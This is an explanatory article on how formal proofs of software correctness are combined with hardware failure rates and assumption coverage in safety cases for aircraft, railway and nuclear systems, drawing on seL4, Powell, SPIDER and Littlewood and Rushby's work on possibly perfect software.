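# Combining formal proofs with hardware failure rates in safety arguments

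## What does a proof about a computer assume, and what does a failure rate measure?

Computers fly aircraft and keep trains apart, and the people who approve these systems want to know how likely a dangerous failure is. Two fields help answer that question. Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a program meets its specification, a precise description of what the program should do. Reliability engineering uses statistics to estimate how often physical parts fail. A safety argument for a whole system generally needs both, because a program that has been proved correct still runs on a chip that can break.

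It isn't obvious how to combine a proof with a failure rate. A theorem either holds or it doesn't, while the safety requirements for large systems are numerical. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, the computer scientist John Rushby gives the example of flight control, where the probability of failure should stay below 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per hour. He points out that correctness is absolute and has no such number.

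### A proof is a conditional statement

Program proof in its modern form dates from 1969, when Tony Hoare introduced the notation P{Q}R in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. It means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. His example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The remainder r starts at x and the quotient q at zero. While y is no larger than r, the program subtracts y from r and adds one to q. Hoare proved that whenever the program stops, x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. For 17 divided by 5 it gives q = 3 and r = 2, but the proof covers every pair of non-negative whole numbers, including pairs that are never tested.

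The proof assumes that the machine satisfies certain axioms of arithmetic. Hoare noted that computers differ, for instance, in what happens when a program adds one to the largest number the machine can hold: the program may stop, the number may stay the same, or it may wrap round to zero. Each behaviour is a separate axiom, and a proof that relies on one of them holds only for machines that satisfy it. The full theorem is therefore that if the hardware satisfies the axioms (the hardware assumption) and the inputs meet the stated conditions, every execution meets the specification. Hoare thought that logic might one day cover the program, the compiler (which translates the program into machine instructions) and the circuit design, so that confidence in the results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

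Suppose that a stray particle strikes the memory cell that holds q just after the division ends. In binary, 3 is 011, and flipping the first bit makes it 111, which is 7, so r + y × q is now 37 instead of 17. Hoare's theorem is still true, but it concerns a machine whose memory keeps what the program put there, so it no longer applies to this one. A conditional with a false premise is true whatever happens next, so it gives no protection. *Assumptions weaken properties* (2026), from the newsletter Computer Things, concludes that every added assumption makes a guarantee weaker, so "No cosmic bit flips => things work" is a weaker promise than "things work". It adds that finding out whether an assumption holds is a different problem from verifying the code, and perhaps a harder one.

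A real example is the microkernel seL4. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which controls access to memory and keeps programs from interfering with one another. seL4's developers proved, with software that checks each logical step, that the kernel's machine code does what its abstract specification describes "and nothing more". They list their premises in *What the Proofs Assume*. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm processors and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly. They also assume that devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave correctly. Finally, they assume that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, stays inside its rated operating conditions, and is not tampered with.

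Most of these premises could in principle be proved. The seL4 developers have already proved an earlier version of the start-up code correct. The hardware premise is the hardest to remove, because some assumptions about the physical world always remain, and methods other than proof have to support them. The developers write that the proof's predictions do not apply if a cosmic ray changes memory.

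The seL4 developers report that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since they finished the proof in 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of assumption the proof makes, including those about hardware, so the assumptions are where to look for defects in a system like this one.

In *Fault Tolerance Through Redundant Execution on COTS Multicores*, Shen, Heiser and Elphinstone (2019) deliberately violated the proof's assumption that the hardware works correctly. They ran a database on seL4, flipped random bits in memory, and used a client program to send requests and check the answers. On an ordinary PC processor, 60,000 flips led to 2,297 observed errors, or about 4%. In 1,001 of those cases, the client received corrupted data. In further runs, with several copies of the whole system running side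 by side, flips caused eight exceptions inside the kernel, which the proof rules out on working hardware. According to the logs for one configuration, corrupted kernel instructions caused two of its three exceptions.

That 4% is not a fixed rate, because the harm a flip does depends heavily on where it lands and what the program is doing. Shen and colleagues flipped bits in processor registers (the few storage slots that a processor computes with directly) during a checksum calculation. Of 2,872 flips, 2,500 (87%) caused crashes or wrong results. They had picked a calculation that reacts to any changed bit.

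### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions for the stages of such an event. A failure happens when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error. In the division example, the particle strike is the fault, the 7 in memory is the error, and the failure happens when the program gives the user 7 instead of 3.

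An error may never lead to a failure. The program might overwrite q before reading it, or the system might correct it from a spare copy. Many errors disappear this way, as most of the flips in the database experiment did. A fault can also lie dormant for years until some input activates it. Whether an event is called a fault or a failure depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, so the failure of a memory chip is a fault in the computer that contains it. The counts of chip failures below are therefore counts of faults in the whole system, and only some of those faults do damage.

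Random hardware faults are physical events whose timing engineers treat as chance. A transient fault, such as a bit flip from a particle strike, corrupts a value once but leaves the chip unharmed, so writing the value again clears it. A permanent fault, such as a worn-through connection, stays until someone replaces the part.

A systematic fault is a mistake in the design or in the manufacturing process. If a multiplication circuit has the wrong logic for certain pairs of numbers, every chip of that design will give the wrong product for those pairs every time. A design error that the maker documents in a chip already on sale is called an erratum. Makers typically keep finding errata for as long as a processor is in use, according to Avižienis and colleagues.

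Tampering is the third kind. Avižienis and colleagues mention an attacker who heats a memory chip with a hairdryer until its errors let hostile software through. The result may be physically the same as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, but an attacker chooses the moment and the target, so statistics on cosmic rays are of very little use for estimating how often such attacks will happen.

A failure rate directly describes only random faults. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* explains that nobody can predict a particular random failure with certainty. The rate may still be predictable, which is enough for calculation.

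### Rates, and the chance of failure

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour of operation among the parts still working at a given moment. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, compares it to a speedometer reading, which gives the current speed and may change. Rates for chips are so small that the industry uses a unit called the FIT ("failures in time"), which Texas Instruments defines as one failure per billion device-hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so makers add up hours over many chips. For example, 114,000 chips running for a year give about a billion device-hours.

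To get from a rate to a probability, suppose that the rate is constant and call it λ. Cut a period of t hours into n short slices. In each slice a working chip fails with probability of about λt/n, so it survives all of them with probability (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter this tends to e^(−λt), and the probability that the chip has failed by time t is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

which is the exponential model in NIST's *Exponential*. Written as a series, the right-hand side is λt − (λt)²/2 + …, and when λt is small everything after the first term is negligible. Hence the rule that engineers use constantly: the probability of failure is about rate times time. The rule always errs on the high side, by less than (λt)²/2.

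*Formal Methods And Argument-based Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2010) puts the rate of random hardware failures at about 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 1,000 FIT. The table compares the rule with the exact formula at that rate.

| Period | Rate × time | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 1 year (8,760 hours) | 0.00876 | 0.00872 |
| 10 years | 0.0876 | 0.0839 |
| 1,000,000 hours (114 years) | 1 | 0.632 |

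The rule is practically exact for a flight or a year of operation. It is useless by the last row, which is also suspect because no one expects a chip to last 114 years.

The constant rate is an assumption. Over a product's life, failure rates usually follow a bathtub curve. They start high, as parts with manufacturing flaws fail in the first weeks or months, stay level for most of the useful life, and rise again as materials wear out. Published figures such as those in Analog Devices' *Know Your Safety Application Notes* refer to the level period. The constant-rate model suits particle strikes well, since NIST gives the arrival of cosmic-ray particles as a natural example of a constant rate. The chip survives each upset and can suffer another, so λt is the expected number of upsets and F(t) is the chance of at least one.

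An emergency shutdown system may sit idle for months before it is needed. Engineers rate such equipment by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protection system fails when called on to act. ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018) describes the average value as the probability that the device is in a failed state when the demand arrives. If failures stay hidden until someone tests the device, and tests come every T hours, the chance that a device with failure rate λ has already failed climbs from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next, and averages about λT/2. This average depends on the test schedule as much as on the device. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, it is roughly 1 in 230 with yearly tests and about 1 in 2,700 with monthly tests.

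### Chance in the world and doubt about the world

All of this arithmetic treats λ as known. In practice someone has estimated it, and the estimate may be wrong. This uncertainty is different from the randomness that λ describes. Rushby explains the difference with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Even someone who knows the bias can't predict exactly how many heads will come up in 100 tosses, only that there will be about 70, give or take 5 or so. This is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, and studying the coin doesn't reduce it. Someone who doesn't know the bias also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from incomplete knowledge of the world. They can reduce it by tossing the coin more times or by looking at how the mint made it. After 10,000 tosses they know the bias to within about half a percentage point, but the number of heads in the next 100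 tosses will still vary by about 5 either way.

For a chip, uncertainty about when the next particle will strike is aleatory, while uncertainty about the value of λ is epistemic. If an airline has a thousand identical computers, chance differences between them average out, and the yearly number of failures comes close to the number expected from the true λ. But if the estimate of λ is ten times too low, it is ten times too low for all thousand computers. More failure data would improve the estimate, but the more reliable a product is, the less failure data engineers have to establish its reliability, which NIST calls a paradox.

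Design errors combine the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Rushby observes that a software bug causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur, so the bug itself is not random. The circumstances, however, do arise by chance. The same reasoning applies to a mistake in a processor's circuits. We may not know whether the mistake exists, and when a program will trigger it depends partly on chance.

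All of this goes into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. Engineers often call it a "safety case" when it covers only safety. For a train's braking computer, the top claim might be that it sends a dangerous command less than once in 100 million hours. That claim depends on several others. One is that the specification correctly describes safe braking, which needs reviews and tests because formal proofs, in the words of the seL4 developers, "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Another is that the software meets the specification if the hardware follows its model. The evidence for this is the proof, together with a judgement of the probability of imperfection, which is the chance that a critical fault remains despite the proof.

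The remaining claim is that the hardware follows its model, or departs from it only in ways the design can tolerate. For fault-tolerant designs, Rushby splits the work into two steps. Engineers first write a fault model that specifies which faults may occur, how many and when, and prove that the system tolerates all of them. They then estimate the probability that real faults will fall within the model, which is called assumption coverage. The top claim depends on both the proof and the estimate.

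## How can a theorem and a failure rate be combined into one number?

Suppose someone has proved that a system is safe whenever an assumption A holds. The system can then be unsafe only when A is false. Every unsafe outcome is also an outcome in which A is false, and an event can't be more probable than a wider event that contains it, so

P(unsafe) ≤ P(A is false)

The proof shows that the system is safe whenever assumption A holds, so P(unsafe) ≤ P(A is false). Failure data give the probability on the right. Suppose A is "no memory bit changes by accident during a ten-hour flight". If such changes occur at 1,000 FIT, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, multiplying the rate by ten hours gives P(A is false) ≈ 10⁻⁵, so at most 10 flights in a million are unsafe.

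Splitting the probability into two cases shows how pessimistic this is:

P(unsafe) = P(unsafe given A) × P(A) + P(unsafe given not-A) × P(not-A)

The proof makes the first term zero. It gives no information about what happens when A is false, so the bound sets P(unsafe given not-A) to 1, which assumes that every bit flip makes the system unsafe. Using the 4% from the database test on seL4 instead would cut the bound by a factor of 25. But the argument would then depend on an experiment as well as a proof, and that percentage varies with the program and with where the flips occur.

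### Adding up several assumptions

Proofs about real systems have many premises. If safety follows when A₁, A₂, … Aₙ all hold, it can fail only if at least one of them is false, and

P(unsafe) ≤ P(A₁ is false) + P(A₂ is false) + … + P(Aₙ is false)

Mathematicians call this the union bound. Suppose that in a million flights, memory changes break one assumption on 10 flights, a drifting clock breaks another on 2, and late messages break a third on 5. Then at most 17 flights have a broken assumption. If some flights have more than one of these problems, they are counted more than once and the true number is lower, possibly as low as 10. Overlap can only make the sum too high, so nobody has to show that the assumptions fail independently.

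Multiplying the probabilities requires the three problems to be independent. If they are, the chance that all three assumptions hold is 0.99999 × 0.999998 × 0.999995. This corresponds to 16.9999 bad flights per million instead of 17, which is practically no difference.

Engineers can multiply chances of failure only if the failures are independent. If two redundant computers each fail on 10 flights in a million, multiplication predicts one double failure in ten billion flights. If every failure comes from a cause that disables both computers, such as overheating, double failures happen on 10 flights in a million, 100,000 times as often. The union bound doesn't solve this problem, because "at most one computer fails" becomes one of the assumptions, and someone still has to estimate the chance that it is false, using evidence on how often redundant computers fail together.

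All the terms must cover the same period, so engineers have to convert hourly rates into probabilities per flight before adding them. They can also add a term for the chance that the proof is wrong.

White (2021), in the NASA report *Establishing Fault Tolerance for a Class of Systems by Experiment*, applies the same addition to the estimates that go into the calculation. Any experiment can give a misleading estimate by bad luck. If a calculation uses several estimates, the chance that at least one is misleading is no more than the sum of their separate chances, again without assuming independence. For a target of one in a billion and four estimates, White allows each estimate a 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of being misleading, a quarter of the total. White thinks it seems intractable to measure a computer's recovery from faults with that much confidence.

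### Assumption coverage

David Powell, a researcher at the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, applied this kind of reasoning to fault-tolerant computers in a 1992 paper, *Failure Mode Assumptions and Assumption Coverage*. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, gives the idea as a formula. If X stands for all the assumptions together,

P(property holds) = P(property holds given X) × P(X) + ε

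Here P(X) is the assumption coverage, and ε is the chance that X fails but the system behaves correctly anyway. A valid proof makes P(property holds given X) equal to 1.

Powell calls coverage an upper bound on dependability, which looks like the reverse of the inequality above. The difference is in ε: a system may be more reliable than P(X) because it may happen to work even when its assumptions fail. But the proof gives no reason to expect this, so P(X) is the most anyone can claim from the proof. Designers can still try to make the system more likely to survive outside its assumptions. In lecture slides, Kopetz (2004) recommends a "never-give-up" strategy, a procedure that starts when real faults go beyond the fault model.

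For a typical protocol, Powell lists four assumptions: the number of computers is fixed, computers fail only by crashing, at most k of them fail, and every message arrives within a time limit. The first holds by definition. Powell uses one model to calculate the probability that the second and third both hold, because they concern the same failures. Powell then multiplies this by the probability that messages arrive on time, noting that this step requires independence.

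The timing assumption can be very hard to meet. At 100 messages a second, a ten-hour flight involves 3.6 million messages. To use the union bound to show that the chance of even one late or lost message is below 10⁻⁹, each message's chance of being late or lost must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Assuming less can raise coverage. If assumption X implies assumption Y, then Y holds whenever X does, so Y has at least as much coverage. For example, the assumption that a broken computer stops may be false, but the weaker assumption that it may do anything at all is always true. However, weaker assumptions make the design problem harder, and the solution takes more hardware.

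Tolerating k crashes takes k + 1 computers, since any computer still running gives correct output and one is enough. Tolerating k arbitrary failures takes 3k + 1. To see why three computers can't tolerate one arbitrary failure, suppose that only computer A can read a sensor, and that A is broken and sends 5 to B but 7 to C. B and C then exchange the values they received. B has a 5 from A and a message from C saying that A sent 7, and can't determine whether A or C is at fault. If there is a fourth computer, D, then B, C and D each get three reports of what A sent and can take the majority.

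GUARDS, a late-1990s computer architecture for spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion, offered several versions of this trade, in which using one fewer computer meant justifying one more assumption. According to Powell, it used four computers if a broken one might do anything. Three were enough if messages carried a keyed checksum, which makes it hard for a broken computer to forge messages from the others. Two were enough if each computer checked itself and stopped when it found an error.

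### Two computers or four?

Powell's 1992 paper compared such designs for computers with a mean life of 5 years on a ten-hour mission. Five years is 43,800 hours, so the chance q that a given computer fails during the mission is about 10/43,800, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. Let p be the coverage of the crash assumption. Freiling and Armknecht point out in *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage* that Powell defined this coverage for a component that has already failed. So p = 0.99 means that one failure in a hundred, rather than one mission in a hundred, involves something other than a clean crash.

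Take k = 1 and treat the computers' failures as independent. The two-computer design loses its guarantee if either computer fails without stopping, which has a probability of about 2(1 − p)q, or if both crash, which has a probability of about q². The four-computer design tolerates any single failure and loses its guarantee only when at least two computers fail. There are six possible pairs, so the probability is about 6q², or 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, whatever the value of p. The designs are equally good when

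2(1 − p)q + q² = 6q²

1 − p = 5q/2 ≈ 0.0006

so p is about 0.9994. Two computers are better than four if more than 99.94% of failures are clean crashes, and worse otherwise. The table extends the calculation to k = 2, where the crash design needs three computers and the arbitrary-failure design needs seven.

| Share of failures that are clean crashes (p) | 2 computers, crashes only | 4 computers, any failure | 3 computers, crashes only | 7 computers, any failure |
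|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.999 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.9999 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.999999 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

At p = 0.99, going from two computers to three makes things worse because there is one more machine that can fail badly. At p = 0.9999, the four-computer design is about three times as likely to lose its guarantee as the two-computer design, although it relies on weaker assumptions. Powell argues more generally that weaker assumptions have higher coverage but don't always give a more dependable system.

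The flight-control target of 10⁻⁹ per hour is equivalent to 10⁻⁸ for the mission. Neither design with k = 1 meets this target, even if every failure is a clean crash. Three computers meet it if p is at least 0.999985. Seven meet it without any evidence about p, although their very low calculated failure probability depends heavily on the assumption that the computers fail independently.

Ordinary hardware probably doesn't have a coverage of 0.9994. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) puts ordinary server faults at 4% a year, and silent wrong results from processors at about 0.01% at Google. If both are yearly figures for comparable machines, roughly one failure in 400 breaks the crash assumption, and p is about 0.9975. At that value, the two-computer design is nearly four times as likely to lose its guarantee as the four-computer one.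 Computers that check themselves should do better, but someone has to measure by how much.

*Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes how to combine the results of deliberate fault injection with data on how often faults occur. Let p be the probability that a fault leads to a clean crash. If n injected faults all lead to clean crashes, the confidence that p exceeds 0.9994 is 1 − 0.9994ⁿ. Reaching 99% confidence takes nearly 8,000 faults without an exception, or about 300,000 if the threshold is 0.999985. These figures assume that the injected faults resemble those that occur naturally.

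### The SPIDER study

Latronico, Miner and Koopman (2004), in *Quantifying the reliability of proven SPIDER group membership service guarantees*, calculated how likely the assumption behind a real proof was to hold. SPIDER is a NASA design for fault-tolerant computers, and its group membership service keeps the healthy units in agreement about which units are working. Proofs guarantee this agreement as long as the faults stay within a stated maximum. Latronico and colleagues modelled 12,600 possible configurations of the system and calculated the chance that real faults would exceed the maximum during a one-hour mission.

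The results ranged from less than 10⁻¹¹ to more than 10⁻³, a factor of over 100 million. At the low end, the fault assumption would use less than a hundredth of a failure budget of 10⁻⁹. At the high end, it would fail more than once in a thousand hours, and the proof would be of little use to an aircraft designer even though every step is valid.

The reliability of the maximum-fault assumption differed greatly between types of fault, which accounted for much of the spread. Engineers call a fault benign if every healthy unit can recognise it, symmetric if all units receive the same wrong value, and asymmetric if different units receive different values, as in the sensor example. Asymmetric faults take the most spare units to tolerate, so a configuration needs more spares if many asymmetric faults are expected.

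Latronico and colleagues also compared the strategy SPIDER had been using to respond to faults, which was designed for permanent faults, with one designed for transient faults. At the rates of transient faults expected in aerospace, the second strategy did better in most of the cases they examined. This is probably because a unit hit by a particle works again once its memory has been restored, so shutting it out permanently wastes a spare.

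If each of four units is faulty with probability q, a system that tolerates one fault exceeds its limit with a probability of about 6q². A thousandfold increase in q raises that probability about a millionfold, which is how the range can get so wide.

### Getting a tighter number

The exact wording of an assumption can matter as much as the quality of the parts. White's *Designing Fault-Injection Experiments for the Reliability of Embedded Systems* describes a controller with seven computers and 42 links between them. Its chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be below one in a billion. The computers each have permanent faults at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the links at 10⁻⁵ per hour. Transient faults are ten times as common.

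These rates add up to about 0.047 faults per flight. Seven computers are enough to tolerate two arbitrary computer failures, so suppose a proof assumes at most two faults of any kind per flight. If faults arrive independently, the chance of three or more is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is 17,000 times the target.

That assumption is needlessly strict, because a transient fault that the system has already recovered from does no harm when the next fault arrives. White derives an upper bound on the probability of system failure that accounts for recovery. The bound uses the parts' failure rates, the flight length and the average recovery times, which engineers can measure by injecting faults.

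White's later report replaces the pessimistic 1 in the basic inequality with test results. It sorts flights by the faults that occur on them. Some combinations are known to be harmless, some count as fatal without further argument, and engineers test the rest in the laboratory:

P(failure) = P(failure given a tested combination) × P(tested combination) + P(fatal combination)

Demonstrating a failure probability of one in a billion by testing alone, with matching confidence, would take 21 billion flights without a failure. White calculates that 7,000 aircraft flying continuously would need 3,000 years to do this. If a separate argument shows that the system works when nothing is broken, the tests only have to cover the time between a fault and recovery.

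Proving safety separately from other properties can also help. Frank and colleagues analysed protocols that let a group of servers agree on a sequence of operations, assuming that each server independently has a 1% chance of failing. Raft, which tolerates only crashes, works correctly 99.97% of the time with three servers, and PBFT, which tolerates arbitrary failures, works correctly 99.94% of the time with four.

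With five servers, PBFT officially tolerates one fault, the same as with four. But each decision now needs approval from four of the five servers, and any two groups of four share at least three members. Healthy servers can therefore disagree only if at least three servers are faulty, which has a probability of about 0.001%. Two faults are enough to stop the system from making progress, which happens about 0.1% of the time. Requiring "at most one fault" for both agreement and progress would therefore overstate the risk of disagreement a hundredfold. The fifth server helps most where stopping is safe, as it is for many trains but not for an aircraft in flight.

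A proof can also include the probabilities. *Outcome Separation Logic* (2023) presents a logic for reasoning about programs with random behaviour. In one example, three processes each broadcast a value over a network, and each broadcast is assumed to fail 1% of the time. Under that assumption, the proof shows that if two particular processes start with the same value, they reach agreement with a probability of at least 97%. The union bound gives the same figure, since three 1% chances of failure add up to 3%.

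*Towards “Ultra-Reliable” CPS* (Gujarati, 2020) calculates upper limits on failure rates for networks of ordinary commercial computers that control machinery. The method divides a system into parts, any one of which can make the whole system fail, finds an upper limit in FIT for each part, and adds the limits. It treats a redundant pair of computers as one part, because adding their separate failure rates would count the loss of either computer as a failure of the system.

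Gujarati also found that the common practice of using the worst failure rate for every component can underestimate how often a system fails. In one simulation, three processes exchanged values, and one of them sometimes crashed and sometimes sent corrupted messages. The protocol failed less often when that process crashed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per microsecond than when it crashed at 10⁻¹⁰, because a crashed process can't send corrupted messages.

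Raising any term in the union bound can only raise the total, so worst-case error rates for the components are safe to use. But the bound is pessimistic, and when engineers calculate P(unsafe) directly to avoid this, the result can fall as an error rate rises. Gujarati's solution is an upper limit on P(unsafe) that provably never falls when an error rate rises, which makes worst-case rates safe to use again.

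## How likely is it that a formally verified component is free of design faults?

The union bound can include another term for the chance that a proof is wrong, or that it proves something other than what its users believe. Failure statistics help little in estimating this term, because software doesn't wear out. Random testing helps only down to failure probabilities of about 10⁻⁴, according to Rushby. Under aviation guidelines, developers instead have to show that software is correct, and they have more objectives to meet when a failure would be more serious. The level for software that could cause "hazardous" failures has eight more objectives than the level below, and Rushby is puzzled about why meeting them should cut the probability of failure from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ per hour.

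### Possible perfection

In 2000 Bev Littlewood, who studied software reliability at City University in London, proposed a way to link proofs with failure rates. Proofs and reviews support a claim that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however much it is used, but they don't measure how often it fails. An assessor who can't be certain that the program is perfect can call it "possibly perfect" and estimate the probability that it is.

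A program is correct if it meets its specification, but it can still be imperfect if the specification is wrong. Suppose a specification tells a train to brake above 120 km/h on a line where the safe limit is 100 km/h. A program that follows it exactly can still cause a crash, so it is correct but imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, count only critical failures as imperfections, so a program that writes the wrong date in its log may be perfect even though it is incorrect.

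A finished program either contains a critical fault or doesn't, but we can still give a probability that it does. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, explain this probability with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a program that comparable teams might have written for the same problem by the same methods. If the black balls are the imperfect programs, the probability of imperfection is the chance of drawing a black one.

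Rushby connects this number to failure with the same two-case argument that gave the earlier bound on P(unsafe), taking "the software is perfect" as the assumption. Perfect software never fails, and at worst imperfect software always fails, so

P(fails) ≤ P(imperfect)

The chance that software is imperfect limits the chance that it will ever fail, however much it is used. If software has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, its chance of ever failing is at most 1 in 10,000. The same limit applies to the chance that any copy in a fleet ever fails, since identical copies are either all perfect or all imperfect. By contrast, a protection system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each demand has about a 1% chance of failing at least once in 100 demands.

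### How a verification can mislead

A proof makes imperfection less likely, but how much less depends on what could have gone wrong with the verification. Developers may have misunderstood what the system needs to do. Rushby thinks this is the main cause of failure in safety-critical systems, yet leaves it out of the calculation. The components are small monitors and backups whose requirements come straight from the safety case, so a mistake in them would discredit the whole case. Doubt about the requirements still has to be counted somewhere, because perfection includes having the right ones.

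Developers may also make mistakes when they translate correct requirements into logic. If the formal statements contradict each other, they imply everything, including that the program is safe. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) gives an example in the proof assistant Coq. A user means to assume that some natural number is less than 10, but types 0 instead of 10. No natural number is less than 0, so Coq will let the user prove anything from this assumption. Engineers can rule out contradictions by giving an example that satisfies all the statements at once.

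A statement that is consistent but wrong is harder to catch, and Rushby considers this the biggest danger. When researchers ran automated checks on a number of specifications written without such tools, most had flaws. Rushby recommends challenging a specification by proving consequences that should follow from it and checking that statements that should be false have counterexamples.

A proof may also be incomplete. It may cover an algorithm but not the C code that implements it, or the C code but not the machine code. Finally, the proof tool may accept a false theorem. Nonspecialists tend to worry most about this. Rushby worries about it least, partly because some tools rely on a very small core. The core of the HOL Light prover, for example, has about 400 lines, and a stronger version of the prover has verified it.

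| Hazard | Main defence | Probability Rushby suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong requirements | Safety analysis of the whole system | Outside the calculation |
| Contradictory specification | Exhibit something that satisfies it | None, if engineers do this |
| Specification that says the wrong thing | Prove expected consequences, run the specification | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Gaps between the proof and the running program | Test the program on its real platform | About 10⁻⁴ |
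| Tool that accepts a false theorem | Small, verified or diverse proof checkers | 10⁻⁵ or less |

These figures are for a component whose total probability of imperfection should be about 10⁻⁴. They add up to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, which matches that target only to the nearest order of magnitude. They are judgements about what a careful assessor could plausibly believe, and the ranking comes from Rushby's personal experience. A component without a backup might need a probability of imperfection of 10⁻⁶ or less, and Rushby leaves open whether anyone could credibly claim that.

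### A complex channel with a simple backup

Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Two separate systems can shut down its reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was correct, so the requirement was a probability of failure on demand of at most 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired, doesn't depend on software, and is simple enough that someone might claim it has no design faults.

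Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. On a randomly chosen demand, A fails with probability pA. B is imperfect with probability pB. Either channel can shut the reactor down, which leaves one dangerous combination:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A works | Safe | Safe |
| A fails | Safe | Assumed unsafe |

In the last case B might still work, but Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Therefore

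P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

The multiplication requires A's failure on a demand and B's imperfection to be independent once pA and pB are known. They are independent because B's imperfection doesn't depend on the demand. B either has a fault or has none from the time its engineers finish it. The failures of two ordinary channels don't meet this condition, because a demand that makes one fail is often difficult for the other too. A's failure and B's imperfection are like draws from two separate urns, one holding demands and the other holding possible versions of B. Drawing an imperfect version of B doesn't change the chance of drawing a demand that A gets wrong.

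We can't replace "B is perfect" with "B has a valid proof" in this argument. A program with a valid proof can still fail if its specification is wrong, so the "safe" in the table's bottom row would no longer be guaranteed.

### When doubts about the two channels are linked

Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be correlated even though the events are independent. If A fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and doubt B as well.

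Suppose the assessor thinks the project is equally likely to have gone well, with pA = 0.0001 and pB = 0.001, or badly, with pA = 0.0019 and pB = 0.019. The product of the averages, 0.001 and 0.01, is 10⁻⁵. But the average of the two possible products is 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, nearly twice as high, because pA and pB are both high if the project went badly.

An assessor could in principle describe the link with a joint probability distribution, but people find this very hard. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the link can come only from something the channels share, such as an interpretation of the requirements. They let C be the probability of a shared flaw, and assume that such a flaw makes A certain to fail and B certain to be imperfect. This gives a bound with three parameters:

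P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates of pA and pB, supposing that there is no shared flaw.

An Airbus A340 incident in February 2005 shows what C has to cover. Two engines stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Of the two computers that controlled the fuel pumps, the one judged healthier was in charge, but a fault prevented it from sending commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device's alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health.

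For Sizewell B, PA could be the required 10⁻³. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻² for PB and 10⁻⁵ for C as cautious values for a well-designed system of this type, though these are not official figures for the plant. The bound is then

10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

or 1 in 50,000 demands, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the primary system alone. Better channels would not help much. With PA and PB both at 10⁻⁴, their product would be only 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby think assessors could plausibly put the chance of a shared flaw as low as 10⁻⁷. They use 10⁻⁵, a recommended limit for common-cause claims in British civil nuclear systems, so that C also absorbs any link between the assessor's beliefs.

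C matters less over the life of the plant than it does on a single demand. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a reactor's protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years. In those 100 demands, A has at most a 10% chance of failing at least once, so the chance that the whole system ever fails is at most about C + 0.1 × PB, or 1 in 1,000. C contributes only 1% of that total, because A can fail on any demand, while a shared flaw is either present or absent for the plant's whole life. Better evidence about B could therefore lower the lifetime bound far more than a smaller C could.

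All these figures concern design faults. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures, which they consider small by comparison and easy to add to the model.

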